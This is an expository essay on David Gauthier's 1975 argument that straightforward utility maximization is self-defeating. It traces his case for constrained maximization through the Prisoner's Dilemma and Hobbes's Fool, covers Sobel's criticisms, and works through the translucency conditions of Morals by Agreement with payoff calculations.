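# Gauthier's "Reason and Maximization" (1975) and the argument that straightforward maximization is self-defeating

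## What problem was the 1975 paper trying to solve?

In *Reason and Maximization* (1975), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier (1932–2023) asks whether acting rationally is the same as maximizing. Economists assume that people are rational, by which they mean that people maximize utility, getting as much as they can of what they prefer. Gauthier argues that rationality and maximization are different, at least in the ordinary sense of maximizing. People who always choose what is best for themselves shut themselves out of agreements that would leave them better off, so he concludes that a rational person would adopt a different standard, constrained maximization. Gauthier spent much of his career trying to derive morality from what self-interested people would rationally agree to, a project that first reached full form in his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

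The question matters beyond economics because, as Gauthier points out, the two main schools of moral and political thought in the English-speaking world both equate reason with maximizing. Contractarians explain morality as the principles that rational people would adopt together to maximize their well-being. Utilitarians hold that a rational and moral person seeks the greatest happiness of mankind and treats that happiness as their own. If the equation is wrong, both schools rest on a mistaken view of reason.

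### Utility and maximizing

Utility is a number that measures how strongly a person prefers an outcome. In his Stanford lecture *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) compares the utility scale to temperature. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but once they are fixed the unit stays constant, so differences between utilities are meaningful. They have to be meaningful because people often choose without knowing what will happen. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. An even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, so a maximizer chooses it over a sure 4 but not over a sure 6.

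A maximizer need not be selfish in the everyday sense. A person's utilities come from their preferences, whatever those are, and these may include a good deal of concern for other people. Gauthier's egoist is only a person whose interests have no necessary link with the interests of others. Maximizing also doesn't require comparing one person's utilities with another's.

A straightforward maximizer, in Gauthier's vocabulary, always chooses the act with the highest expected utility for themselves, given what they expect others to do. It is hard to see what could be wrong with this for a person choosing alone. The trouble arises only in some dealings with other people. In the lecture's example, Jane wants to go to Ann's party, but only if Brian stays away. If Brian's coming depends on whether his father needs him to deliver pizza, Jane can estimate the chance that he will come and decide accordingly.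 But if Brian wants to go only if Jane will be there, her choice depends on what she expects him to do, and his depends on what he expects her to do. Gauthier calls the first kind of choice parametric and the second strategic, and claims that egoism succeeds in the first and fails in the second. Buyers and sellers in a perfectly competitive market take prices as given, so their choices are parametric even though they deal with other people. This may be part of why maximizing looks so obviously right to anyone who has the market in mind.

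### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of strategic choice going wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), an entry since revised, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation usually get the credit for it. In 1950 they had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story. A prosecutor holds two prisoners in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only of a minor offense.

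Staying silent is cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing is defecting. In the table, the players are Row and Column, and Row's utility comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for Row either way, so it strictly dominates cooperating, and the same holds for Column. Maximizing expected utility also favors defecting. If Row thinks that Column will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is therefore better by 1 for any value of *p*, even if Row is certain that Column will cooperate.

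So two straightforward maximizers both defect and get 1 each. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice, since whoever switched to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0. It is the only equilibrium, because if both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting, and if only one cooperates, that player can raise theirs from 0 to 1 by defecting.

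Yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An outcome is optimal (or Pareto-optimal, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto) if no one can have more without someone else having less. Mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes that fails this test, since both players would get 2 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. The lopsided outcomes pass because any change that helps the victim would leave the lone defector with less than 3. Optimality therefore rules out waste but doesn't require fairness.

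With these payoffs, I gain 2 when the other player cooperates rather than defects, and I lose 1 when I cooperate rather than defect. Each player therefore gains more from the other's restraint than they lose from their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this property led Gauthier to give the dilemma such a central place in moral philosophy.

Letting the players talk beforehand doesn't solve the problem. They can see that 2 is better than 1 and promise each other to cooperate, but the payoffs are the same when they choose. Row still does better by breaking the promise, getting 3 instead of 2 if Column cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if Column doesn't. Most people feel bad about breaking their word or worry about who will hear of it, but the utilities should already include this. If it lowers the utility of breaking the promise by more than 1, the players aren't in a Prisoner's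 Dilemma. The hard cases are those where a player still does better by breaking the promise after counting everything they care about.

### Hobbes's Fool

Thomas Hobbes had faced the same difficulty in *Leviathan* (1651). In his state of nature, there is no government and each person may do whatever they judge necessary to stay alive, which leads to a war of all against all. Mintoff, in *Gauthier on Rational Cooperation*, treats this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a common reading for which he cites Gauthier's own book on Hobbes, *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969). I am better off keeping my right to use force whatever you do, but if we both keep it, we get a tenuous balance of terror instead of a somewhat calmer peace. Hobbes's solution is a covenant, in which people agree to give up part of that right on condition that others do too.

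Hobbes then introduces a character called the Fool. The Fool grants that covenants exist and that breaking them may be called injustice, but he asks whether injustice might sometimes agree with the reason "which dictates to every man his own good". His best plan is to make a covenant, let the others keep it, and break it himself when he can get away with it, which is the outcome worth 3 in the table.

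In the doctoral thesis *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, Uzan-Milofsky (2006) follows Gauthier's reading of Hobbes's reply to the Fool. On this reading, no one can survive alone in a state of war, so everyone needs allies. The others will either shut out someone who breaks covenants or keep him only because they have misjudged him, and he can't count on that mistake. A breach may therefore turn out well, but nobody can reasonably expect it to. This is a weak answer to the Fool. Uzan-Milofsky objects that betrayal is less likely to be noticed in a larger society, and that a person may sensibly run a small risk for a large gain. Hobbes also accepts the Fool's standard of reasoning and disputes only his calculation of advantage, so he has no answer when that calculation is correct.

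Hobbes didn't rely on this argument to secure peace. He thought words were "too weak to bridle men's ambition", and that people need a sovereign who can make them keep their agreements by threatening a punishment greater than the benefit they expect from breaking them. In the table that benefit is always 1, so any penalty over 1 makes cooperation the dominant choice if every defector is punished. If the sovereign catches only half of them, the penalty has to be over 2.

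Enforcement by a sovereign works where someone can set it up and fund it, because it replaces the Prisoner's Dilemma with a different game. But it gives no one a reason to keep a covenant as such. Gauthier had already complained in *Practical Reasoning* (1963) that the sovereign bypasses the act of covenanting, since people keep to the terms because they fear punishment, not because they agreed to them. Uzan-Milofsky thinks Gauthier's whole theory was motivated by the wish to give the Fool a moral answer instead of this political one.

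### Gauthier's work before 1975

The first worked-out attempt came eight years before the paper, in *Morality and Advantage* (Gauthier, 1967). The philosopher Kurt Baier had described morality as a set of rules for overruling self-interest wherever it is in everyone's interest that everyone should set it aside. Gauthier says that Baier never explains how this is possible, and sets out to show that it is. He examines the thesis that morality is a system of principles that benefits everyone if everyone acts on it, but requires some people to do things that are bad for them. By "bad" he means that the person suffers a loss they never recover, so an honest shopkeeper who gives up a quick profit and gets it back from returning customers has made no sacrifice.

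Gauthier's model is a disarmament pact between two nations, A and B, who rank the possible outcomes in the same order as the players in the table. If each can see what the other is doing, ordinary prudence is enough to keep the pact. A could go from 2 to 3 by rearming alone, but B would see this and rearm too, leaving both with 1. If violations are invisible, what A does can't influence B, so violating is the dominant choice for each, and prudent nations will, in Gauthier's phrase, "adhere openly and violate secretly". Both would be better off if they kept the pact in secret as well. Each would even welcome inspectors, since it gains by making its own violations visible, but inspection isn't always possible, and where it isn't, their prudence keeps them from an outcome both want.

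A system of principles can therefore have the structure that the thesis describes, though Gauthier does not claim that morality has it. If everyone is moral, everyone does better than if everyone is merely prudent, but any one person does better still by being prudent, even when all the others are moral. "Why should we be moral?" has a good answer if it means "why should we all be moral rather than all be something else?", but not if each person is asking on their own behalf. Gauthier concludes that someone who wants a reason for being moral that isn't itself a moral reason can't have one.

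The paper does describe a character who escapes the trap. The "prudent but trustworthy" man accepts that if it is advantageous for him to agree to do something, and he does agree, then he ought to do it, whether or not it is still to his advantage when the time comes. Agreeing is advantageous only if saying you will do the thing and then doing it are together better than anything you could get without saying so. Two nations with this character could disarm in secret. Gauthier shows the character's limits by supposing that A's scientists invent a missile defence that would let A dominate B if both sides dropped the pact. Mutual adherence is now worse for A than no pact at all, so a nation that is only prudent but trustworthy will abandon the pact. A nation that is trustworthy without qualification will keep to it, and Gauthier suggests that such nations, if they know each other to be of this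 kind, can make agreements that the others can't. Neither character has any concern for fairness, so Gauthier does not offer either as a full picture of a moral person.

Two papers from 1974 immediately precede *Reason and Maximization*. In "Rational Cooperation" Gauthier treats society as an instrument that people accept because it gives each of them benefits they can't get otherwise, and, as Uzan-Milofsky recounts, looks for the terms on which rational egoists would cooperate. Part of his answer is that each person has a threshold at which acting on an agreement becomes preferable to maximizing directly. "The Impossibility of Rational Egoism" argues against the egoist's principle itself.

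The 1983 lecture separates two complaints about that principle. The first is that egoism is inconsistent, in that it can't always guide people's choices. For example, whichever of Jane and Brian goes to the party, one of them will have chosen wrongly. The second is that egoism is self-defeating, because egoists fall further short of their own aims than some people who aren't egoists. The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates this second complaint, since the maximizing choice is clear, but two people who make it get 1 each, while two trustworthy people get 2 each.

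This is a problem for anyone who thinks that reason is maximization. When the time comes to perform, breaking the agreement is worth 1 more than keeping it, so keeping it is irrational. Other people can work this out in advance, so they have no grounds for relying on a rational person's word, and no agreement is made. Trustworthy people gain more utility, but they do so by reasoning in a way that the maximizer has to call a mistake. In 1967 Gauthier had accepted that conclusion and treated trustworthiness as a capacity that merely prudent people lack. By 1975 he was asking whether a person who wanted as much utility as possible would go on accepting the standard of rationality that leads to it.

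## How does the 1975 argument work, and what did its first critic answer?

Before asking which standard of rationality a person would choose, Gauthier takes up a more damaging charge, that equating rationality with maximizing is self-contradictory. In *Reason and Maximization* he refers readers to G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore had argued that egoists treat each person's own happiness as the only good thing there is, which is absurd, because several different things can't each be the only good thing. Gauthier restates the charge in terms of utility:

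1. What is rational for one person is rational for everyone. So if it is rational for anyone to maximize their own utility, everyone must judge that it is rational for everyone to do so.
2. If these judgments are correct, everyone's maximizing must give each person the most utility they can have, given what the others get.
3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone's maximizing doesn't do this.
4. So people are wrong to judge each other rational to maximize, and each is therefore wrong to judge this of themselves.

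Step 3 is true, since two maximizers get 1 each when both could have 2. Bad predictions can't be the cause, because Gauthier considers only cases in which everyone's expectations about everyone else are correct.

Gauthier rejects step 2. He holds that Row should judge whether Column is acting rationally by how the act serves Column's utility, not by its effect on Row. The most that A can get is "not the relevant criteria" for judging what other people do (p. 423). Column's defection lowers Row's payoff by 2, and Row may resent it, but Row can still see that Column made the maximizing choice, just as a chess player can recognize an opponent's best move without being glad of it. So it is consistent to hold that each player is rational to defect and that both would be better off if neither did.

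In a note at the end of the paper, Gauthier finds much the same confusion in the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare. Hare held that anyone who makes a moral judgment must be willing to prescribe it for all similar cases, including those in which they would be the person acted upon (the "patient"). Gauthier briefly objects that this conflates the agent with the patient.

### In what sense maximizing is self-defeating

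On page 427 Gauthier settles for the weaker conclusion that equating rationality with straightforward maximizing is, "although not inconsistent", inadequate. It rules out agreements that require someone to refrain from maximizing but leave every party with more than they could get without the agreement. He adds that this doesn't show that rationality is unconnected with maximizing.

Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, explains how this makes maximizing self-defeating, using Derek Parfit's definition. A theory of how to act is "indirectly individually self-defeating" if people who try to achieve the aims it sets achieve them less well on the whole. This can happen through incompetence, such as repeated miscalculation, but Darwall sees that as a fault in the person rather than an objection to the theory. Gauthier is concerned with people who always choose the maximizing act and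 still get less than they would have by following a different theory.

The payoff table alone doesn't establish this. It shows that two maximizers do badly as a pair, but if Row alone had been a different sort of person and cooperated, Row would have got 0 instead of 1. Being a maximizer makes Row worse off only if it affects what Column does. It does if Column can tell what Row is like and makes agreements only with people who will keep them. The 1975 paper makes this connection by assuming that everyone predicts everyone correctly, an assumption that *Morals by Agreement* relaxes.

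### The two conditions

Gauthier's remedy starts by distinguishing two ways of acting. People act independently when each decides separately what to do, as in Hobbes's state of nature. They act interdependently when they agree on a common way of acting, as the members of a civil society do. Gauthier says on page 425 that an agreed way of acting is rational if it leads to an outcome that is optimal for the parties. He then gives a necessary condition of rationality for each way of acting.

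Under the condition of straightforward maximization, a person acting independently acts rationally only if the expected outcome gives them at least as much utility as they could expect from any other act open to them.

Under the condition of constrained maximization, a person acting interdependently acts rationally only if no combination of acts, one for each party, would give that person more utility than the expected outcome does while giving every other party at least as much. If every party meets this condition, the outcome is optimal. If the person has no partners, the clause about other parties does not apply, which leaves only the condition of straightforward maximization. This helps explain why Gauthier can present constrained maximization as a better account of the link between reason and maximizing, and why he says on page 429 that the two conceptions coincide in the state of nature.

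We can apply both conditions to Row's choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Expected outcome (Row, Column) | Does Row's act meet the straightforward condition? | Does Row's act meet the constrained condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (2, 2) | No, defecting would give Row 3 | Yes, Row can get more only if Column gets less |
| Both defect (1, 1) | Yes, cooperating would give Row 0 | No, if both cooperated each would get 2 |
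| Only Row defects (3, 0) | Yes, cooperating would give Row 2 | Yes, no outcome gives Row more than 3 |
| Only Row cooperates (0, 3) | No, defecting would give Row 1 | Yes, Row can get more only if Column gets less |

The constrained condition allows mutual cooperation and rules out mutual defection, and the other condition does the reverse, as Gauthier wants. But the constrained condition also allows both lopsided outcomes. The need for agreement rules these out, since Column would never agree to a plan that gives Row 3 and Column 0 when Column gets 1 without an agreement. Gauthier offers the condition only as a necessary one, and says in a note that he won't introduce a sufficient condition in the paper. That would require a way of choosing among optimal outcomes, a bargaining problem he had begun to work on in "Rational Cooperation".

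The third row of the table is more awkward for Gauthier. It is the outcome Hobbes's Fool hopes for, and it meets both conditions. Gauthier can still call breaking the agreement irrational, on the grounds that Row agreed to act interdependently and then acted independently. But his argument then depends on the claim that a rational person who has made such an agreement will go on acting interdependently, and neither condition establishes that.

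Gauthier also has to address the practice of inferring people's preferences from their choices. If Row cooperates when defecting would yield 3, an economist may conclude that Row didn't prefer the outcome worth 3, so the game was never a Prisoner's Dilemma. Again in a note, Gauthier responds by changing the account of preference for interdependent action. On his account, people's actions reveal their preferences only in combination with their beliefs and the way of acting they have agreed on. Row's cooperation is then compatible with preferring the outcome worth 3, because Row is carrying out a joint plan.

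Hurley recounts in a review of *Rational Deliberation* (2022) that Gauthier went further in his late essays, giving up the view that rational acts must maximize and making Pareto-optimality the standard for interaction generally.

### Choosing a conception of rationality

Gauthier argues on page 431 that a rational person should go on acting interdependently even when breaking the agreement would benefit them more, because people can choose their conception of rationality and would choose one that requires this. He thinks that people get their conceptions of rationality from socialization, and that human nature doesn't fix them. Gauthier insists that the idea of choosing one is intelligible, even though a person seems to need a standard of rationality to make the choice, and that the capacity to make this choice is "itself a necessary part of full rationality".

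He then claims that even economic man, the pure maximizer of economic theory, would choose constrained maximization. Where there is no agreement, the two conceptions recommend the same acts. Where people can make agreements, constrained maximizers who recognize each other get 2 each, and straightforward maximizers get 1. A straightforward maximizer could get 3, but only if their partner wrongly expects them to cooperate, which can't happen if all expectations are correct. Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, makes a related point in Gauthier's favor, that the difficult cases for constrained maximization arise only when someone mispredicts what another person will do, while straightforward maximizers get bad outcomes even when they predict each other perfectly.

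Using maximization to choose its own replacement may seem circular or even incoherent, because if maximization is the correct standard, its rival must be wrong, and if it is incorrect, its recommendation gives no reason to adopt the rival. Dean replies that the two standards conflict only in some dealings with other people. A person can choose a policy alone, before dealing with anyone, and the two standards agree on choices of that kind. Maximization could therefore be right about the choice of a policy and wrong about some of the acts that follow. This removes the incoherence, but it doesn't show that the most advantageous policy to adopt is the correct standard of rationality.

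### The prudent man and the moral man

Gauthier ends by applying the argument to morality (pp. 432–433). The moral man cares about his own well-being as much as the prudent man does. He differs in recognizing that attending only to his own well-being would shut him out of agreements that benefit everyone who takes part. The prudent man can follow this reasoning too, and concludes that it is "rational to become moral, but not rational to be moral". Prudence gives him a reason to start reasoning morally, but it can't justify the particular acts that moral reasoning leads to. Only someone who already reasons morally can justify those acts.

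This is an advance on *Morality and Advantage*, where Gauthier called it a truism that everyone would be worse off if people replaced morality with prudence, however enlightened. He could find no non-moral reason then for an individual to be moral. By 1975 he has a non-moral reason for becoming moral, though the reasons for each moral act are still moral ones. In his 1983 Stanford lecture, he contrasts the resulting view of morality with that of the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls treats principles of justice as the solution to one particular problem of rational choice, while Gauthier thinks people use moral principles to solve such problems when they meet them.

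Hobbesian man can't make this change. He sees that it is rational to enter society, but only force keeps him there, because he still judges every act by his own survival and well-being. Gauthier concludes on page 431 that Hobbesian man never really leaves the state of nature, and that the sovereign produces "only the appearance of civil society". The real difference between the state of nature and civil society has to be in people themselves. Gauthier cites the chapter of *The Social Contract* in which Jean-Jacques Rousseau says that entering civil society changes people by replacing instinct with justice.

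Within a few years Gauthier had decided that this was unfair to Hobbes. In "The Social Contract as Ideology" (1977), he points to a passage about people who want their own reason to settle every dispute. Hobbes compares them to card players who keep using their longest suit as trump after trump has been turned. Gauthier takes this to mean that society needs a shared standard of reason to replace each person's own. He later used the idea to answer the Fool, who keeps using his private reason after agreeing to give it up.

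### Sobel's reply

J. Howard Sobel, who also taught at the University of Toronto, commented on Gauthier's paper when both men presented early versions in June 1974. His comment, *Interaction Problems for Utility Maximizers* (Sobel 1975), appeared later in the same volume of the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* as Gauthier's paper. It begins by describing further problems for maximizers. In one case, two people would both do best if both tended a fire. Suppose, for illustration, that each gets 2 if both tend it, that someone who tends it alone gets 0, and that someone who doesn't tend it gets 1. If Row thinks that Column will tend the fire with probability *p*, tending it is worth 2*p* to Row and leaving it is worth 1, so Row should tend it only if *p* is more than one half. But Column is making the same calculation about Row, and neither can work out how likely the other is to tend the fire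 just from knowing that both are maximizers.

Gauthier had proposed a solution to such cases in his 1974 paper on the impossibility of egoism. Each person knows that both do best if both tend the fire, and each knows that the other knows it. They will therefore make the same decision, so each can treat their own decision as a joint one. Sobel objects that this reasoning, if it worked, would also lead maximizers to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Gauthier can't accept. Sobel also argues that the reasoning fails because neither person's choice influences the other's. If Row left the fire by mistake, Column would not do the same.

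Sobel's reasoning is right, but the fire case does little to weaken Gauthier's main argument. Maximizers who can talk can agree to tend the fire. If each expects the other to keep the agreement, each gets 2 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it, so they need no constraint. As Sugden explains in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Gauthier himself argued in another 1975 paper, "Coordination", that ordinary individually rational choice is enough for people to coordinate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, talking gives maximizers no reason to cooperate.

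Sobel's next point is more threatening. He sets out conditions under which straightforward maximizers could avoid their problems "as surely and as easily" as constrained ones. One possibility he mentions is a premium on keeping certain agreements, which we can think of as extra utility a person gets from keeping their word. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, any premium over 1 makes cooperating after an agreement worthwhile. Sobel asks whether constrained maximizers would ever act differently from straightforward maximizers with suitable premiums, and calls this a hard question that probably doesn't matter much.

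A simple premium wouldn't reproduce constrained maximization. With a premium of 1.5, Row would keep the agreement even when expecting Column to break it, because 0 + 1.5 is more than 1, whereas a constrained maximizer would defect. The premium would have to apply only when Row expects Column to cooperate, and grow with the temptation to defect. Gauthier could add that people with such premiums are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Even so, Sobel has found a gap in Gauthier's argument. If people can change their conception of rationality because they benefit from doing so, perhaps they can change their preferences for the same reason. The dilemma would then give them a reason to change something about themselves, but not necessarily their conception of rationality.

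Sobel also worries that constrained maximizers may not be able to keep their agreements. On page 426 Gauthier says that a constrained maximizer is committed to carrying out an agreement only if all the parties expect each other to do so. Row will then cooperate if Row expects Column to, and vice versa. They follow this rule if both cooperate, but also if neither does. Sobel calls this an "after you" mechanism and suggests that it could make agreements pointless among perfectly informed people, because each would wait for assurance about the other.

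This problem affects the argument, since constrained maximizers are better off only if they cooperate, but it is much less serious than the original one. Maximizers in a Prisoner's Dilemma have reason to defect whatever they expect others to do. Constrained maximizers are in a situation more like the fire case, where there is a good outcome that nobody has reason to abandon, and they at least know from their agreement which outcome to aim for. Gauthier needs to explain how they come to expect cooperation, and his paper on coordination may supply part of the explanation.

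The fire case also raises the question of whether maximization is incomplete, meaning that it sometimes fails to tell people what to do. Sobel gives a more technical example, a game between two players, Row and Column, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In its only equilibrium, each player randomizes, making one move with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. If Column expects Row to do this, all of Column's strategies are equally good, so Column has no reason to use the equilibrium strategy. Row knows this, treats Column's moves as equally likely, and does better by making one move for certain. Perfectly informed maximizers therefore can't settle on the equilibrium. But Sobel denies that such gaps show that maximization is mistaken. They don't favor Gauthier's alternative either, because constrained maximizers act just like straightforward ones when there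 is no agreement, and so face the same gaps.

Gauthier and Sobel disagree most deeply about what follows if economic man would choose to become a constrained maximizer. Sobel denies that this would show anything wrong with straightforward maximization. He distinguishes Gauthier's complaint, which is about the bad effects of being a maximizer, from criticism of maximization on its merits, such as the complaint that the standard axioms of utility theory exclude some perfectly reasonable preferences. He compares Gauthier's argument with the one in D. H. Hodgson's *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967). Act-utilitarianism is the view that people should always do what produces the most happiness, and Hodgson criticized it by pointing to what would happen if people were act-utilitarians.

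In a later paper, *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (1993), Sobel illustrates the underlying idea that whether a desire is rational is a separate question from whether it is rational to cultivate it. Suppose someone is sure that only people who don't want wealth ever get it. That person has a reason to stop wanting wealth if they can. Yet their desire may still be rational, because they want wealth for what it is and what it makes possible, and those things haven't changed.

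The same distinction applies to rationality. Row may have good reason to become a constrained maximizer, yet it may still be irrational for Row to keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit Row more. Gauthier's prudent man believes exactly this. To show that he is wrong, Gauthier needs a principle connecting the benefit of adopting a standard with its correctness. His claim that fully rational people can choose their conception of rationality implies that the prudent man can change his standard, but not that the new standard would be correct.

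## When does a constrained maximizer do better, according to Morals by Agreement?

In 1975 Gauthier assumed that everyone predicts everyone else correctly. Derek Parfit pointed out that this assumption makes people's ways of reasoning visible to everyone they deal with, and Uzan-Milofsky recounts that Gauthier revised the argument in response. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), how much a person gains from being a constrained maximizer depends on how well other people can tell that they are one.

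The book also changes what the person chooses, from a conception of rationality in 1975 to a disposition, which is a settled tendency to decide in a certain way. Gauthier calls this choice a "heuristic device", so he doesn't have to claim that people can change their dispositions at will. He only needs to compare how well people do with each disposition.

Actual agreements also matter less. A constrained maximizer now acts on a joint strategy, which Sugden explains as a combination of strategies, one for each person. I base my action on a joint strategy if I deliberately do my part in it. The people involved may never have made an agreement, and may instead be following a convention or doing what they would have agreed to if they had been able to negotiate.

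### The 1986 definition

Gauthier's definition of a constrained maximizer (p. 167) has two clauses:

1. She is willing to act on a joint strategy if, supposing everyone did so, she could expect at least as much utility as when everyone follows individual strategies, and nearly as much as a fair bargain would give her.
2. She actually does her part if she expects more utility from doing so than she would get if everyone followed individual strategies.

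The principle of minimax relative concession determines the fair bargain. A person's concession is the fraction they give up of the most they could have gained by cooperating, and the principle selects the outcome that makes the largest concession as small as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it selects mutual cooperation.

The second clause covers the risk that others won't do their part. If Row thinks that Column will cooperate with probability *x*, Row expects 2*x* from cooperating and would get 1 if both defected. Row therefore cooperates only if *x* is more than one half. If *x* is 0.8, cooperating is worth 1.6 to Row, which is more than 1, so a constrained maximizer cooperates. Defecting would be worth 2.6, so a straightforward maximizer defects. A constrained maximizer is constrained because she compares cooperating with what she would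 get if nobody cooperated, rather than with what she could get by defecting alone.

The first clause protects people from bad terms. Gauthier calls someone "broadly compliant" if they would accept any joint strategy that is better than nothing, which invites others to offer as little as possible. His constrained maximizer is "narrowly compliant", meaning that she cooperates only on terms that are close to fair.

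### Transparent and opaque people

Gauthier begins with transparent people, each "directly aware of the disposition of his fellows" (quoted in Haji 1989, *The "Inescapable" Prisoner's Dilemma*). A straightforward maximizer gets a payoff of 1 with everyone, because constrained maximizers recognize him and defect. A constrained maximizer gets 2 with other constrained maximizers and 1 with everyone else. If a tenth of the population are constrained maximizers, she expects 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. She does better than the straightforward maximizer as long as she has some chance of meeting another constrained maximizer.

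Opaque people can't detect each other's dispositions. My disposition then has no effect on whether you cooperate with me, so the usual argument for defecting also applies to choosing a disposition. If more than half the population are constrained maximizers, they cooperate with everyone, and a straightforward maximizer gets 1 more than a constrained maximizer would, whoever he meets. If fewer than half are, they expect too little from cooperating, so everyone defects and gets 1. Gauthier accepts this, and rejects the argument for straightforward maximization only where the chance that others will cooperate with me depends on my own disposition.

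### The condition for translucent people

Real people are neither transparent nor opaque. Gauthier calls them translucent, because others can detect their dispositions "not with certainty, but as more than mere guesswork". To find out how good the detection has to be, he sets the payoff for defecting against a cooperator at 1 and the payoff for being exploited at 0. Mutual cooperation pays *u″* and mutual defection pays *u′*, with *u″* larger than *u′*. He then defines three probabilities:

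- *r* is the chance that a randomly chosen partner is a constrained maximizer.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognize each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one fails to recognize him and gets exploited.

Everyone who neither cooperates successfully nor takes part in exploitation gets *u′*. A constrained maximizer meets another with probability *r*, and with probability *p* this raises her payoff from *u′* to *u″*. She meets a straightforward maximizer with probability 1 − *r*, and with probability *q* this lowers her payoff from *u′* to 0. Her expected utility is therefore

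*u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*.

A straightforward maximizer gains only when he exploits someone, which raises his payoff from *u′* to 1. His expected utility is

*u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*).

The first expression is larger than the second if

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/[*r*(*u″* − *u′*)].

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the losses constrained maximizers suffer when others exploit them, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

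Dividing the payoffs in the earlier table by 3 gives *u″* = 2/3 and *u′* = 1/3. The right-hand side then simplifies to 1 + 1/*r*, so *p* must be more than 3 times *q* if half the population are constrained maximizers, and more than 11 times *q* if a tenth are. Since *p* can't be more than 1, constrained maximizers in the second population must keep their rate of being exploited below 1 in 11 even if they always recognize each other.

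Suppose that half the population are constrained maximizers and that *p* is 0.8. If *q* is 0.2, *p* is 4 times *q*, and a constrained maximizer expects 0.433 while a straightforward one expects 0.400. If *q* is 0.4, *p* is only twice *q*, and the constrained maximizer expects 0.400 while the straightforward one expects 0.467. The constrained maximizer does worse in the second case because straightforward maximizers fool her twice as often, although she recognizes other constrained maximizers just as often as before.

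Gauthier therefore doesn't show that constrained maximizers always do better. He says they wouldn't in "a world of Fooles". With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, they do better than straightforward maximizers only if they make up more than a third of the population. Below that share, it is in people's interest to be straightforward maximizers. Sugden notes that Gauthier relies on informal remarks about how translucent people are, and how many are already constrained, to argue that such conditions hold. Gauthier also argues that constrained maximizers have good reason to get better at detecting each other. That is true, but straightforward maximizers have equally good reason to get better at disguise.

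### If other people are choosing too

This calculation holds *r* fixed, so the chooser asks which disposition would serve them best in a population whose dispositions are already settled. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, thinks this is inconsistent, because Gauthier treats the decision whether to cooperate as strategic, with each person responding to what they expect of the other, but treats the choice of a disposition as parametric, as if nobody else were making one. Mintoff considers the reply that the choice is only a heuristic device, and answers that the same question arises about having a disposition. Sobel similarly asks what happens if someone thinks other people's dispositions are not independent of their own.

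To see how much this matters, we can let Row and Column each choose a disposition, using the payoffs above with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2. Row's expected utility comes first in each cell.

| | Column chooses constrained | Column chooses straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses constrained | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.27, 0.47 |
| Row chooses straightforward | 0.47, 0.27 | 0.33, 0.33 |

This now has the structure of Sobel's fire case instead of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the fire case, each person should tend the fire only if the other is likely enough to do so. If both are constrained, neither gains by changing, but the same is true if both are straightforward. Row should choose constraint only if the chance that Column will do so is more than a third, and the same holds for Column. With *q* at 0.4, neither has even this reason to choose constraint, because a straightforward maximizer does at least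 as well whatever the other person chooses.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, similarly argues that Gauthier's result holds only for a single person entering a population of simple rule-followers, who aren't making rational choices themselves. When two rational people face each other, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

Haji gets a more favorable result by assuming that the two choices are correlated. With payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0, and a 0.99 chance that each person chooses the same disposition as the other, constraint has an expected payoff of 8.91 and straightforward maximization 1.09. But the result depends mostly on this correlation, and nothing in Gauthier's account of detection explains it, since detecting my disposition lets you respond to it but doesn't make you share it.

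The objection is much weaker if people are transparent. If *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, a constrained maximizer loses nothing by meeting a straightforward one, so choosing constraint can't do any harm. The risk of being exploited makes the choice depend on what others choose.

Franssen also adds accidental exploitation to the model. This can happen, for example, when two constrained maximizers meet and only one recognizes the other, so that one cooperates and the other defects. Gauthier's formula leaves this out, since his constrained maximizers either both cooperate or both defect. With the payoffs used here, the omission does not affect the threshold. Let *h* be the chance that a constrained maximizer cooperates when she meets another, and *f* the chance that she cooperates when she meets a straightforward maximizer. In the original table, a partner's cooperation always raises one's payoff by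 2, and one's own cooperation always lowers it by 1. A constrained maximizer therefore gains 2*h* − *h* = *h* on average from meeting another and loses *f* from meeting a straightforward maximizer, who gains 2*f* from meeting her. Constraint does better if *rh* − (1 − *r*)*f* exceeds 2*rf*, which means that *h*/*f* must exceed 1 + 1/*r*, as before.

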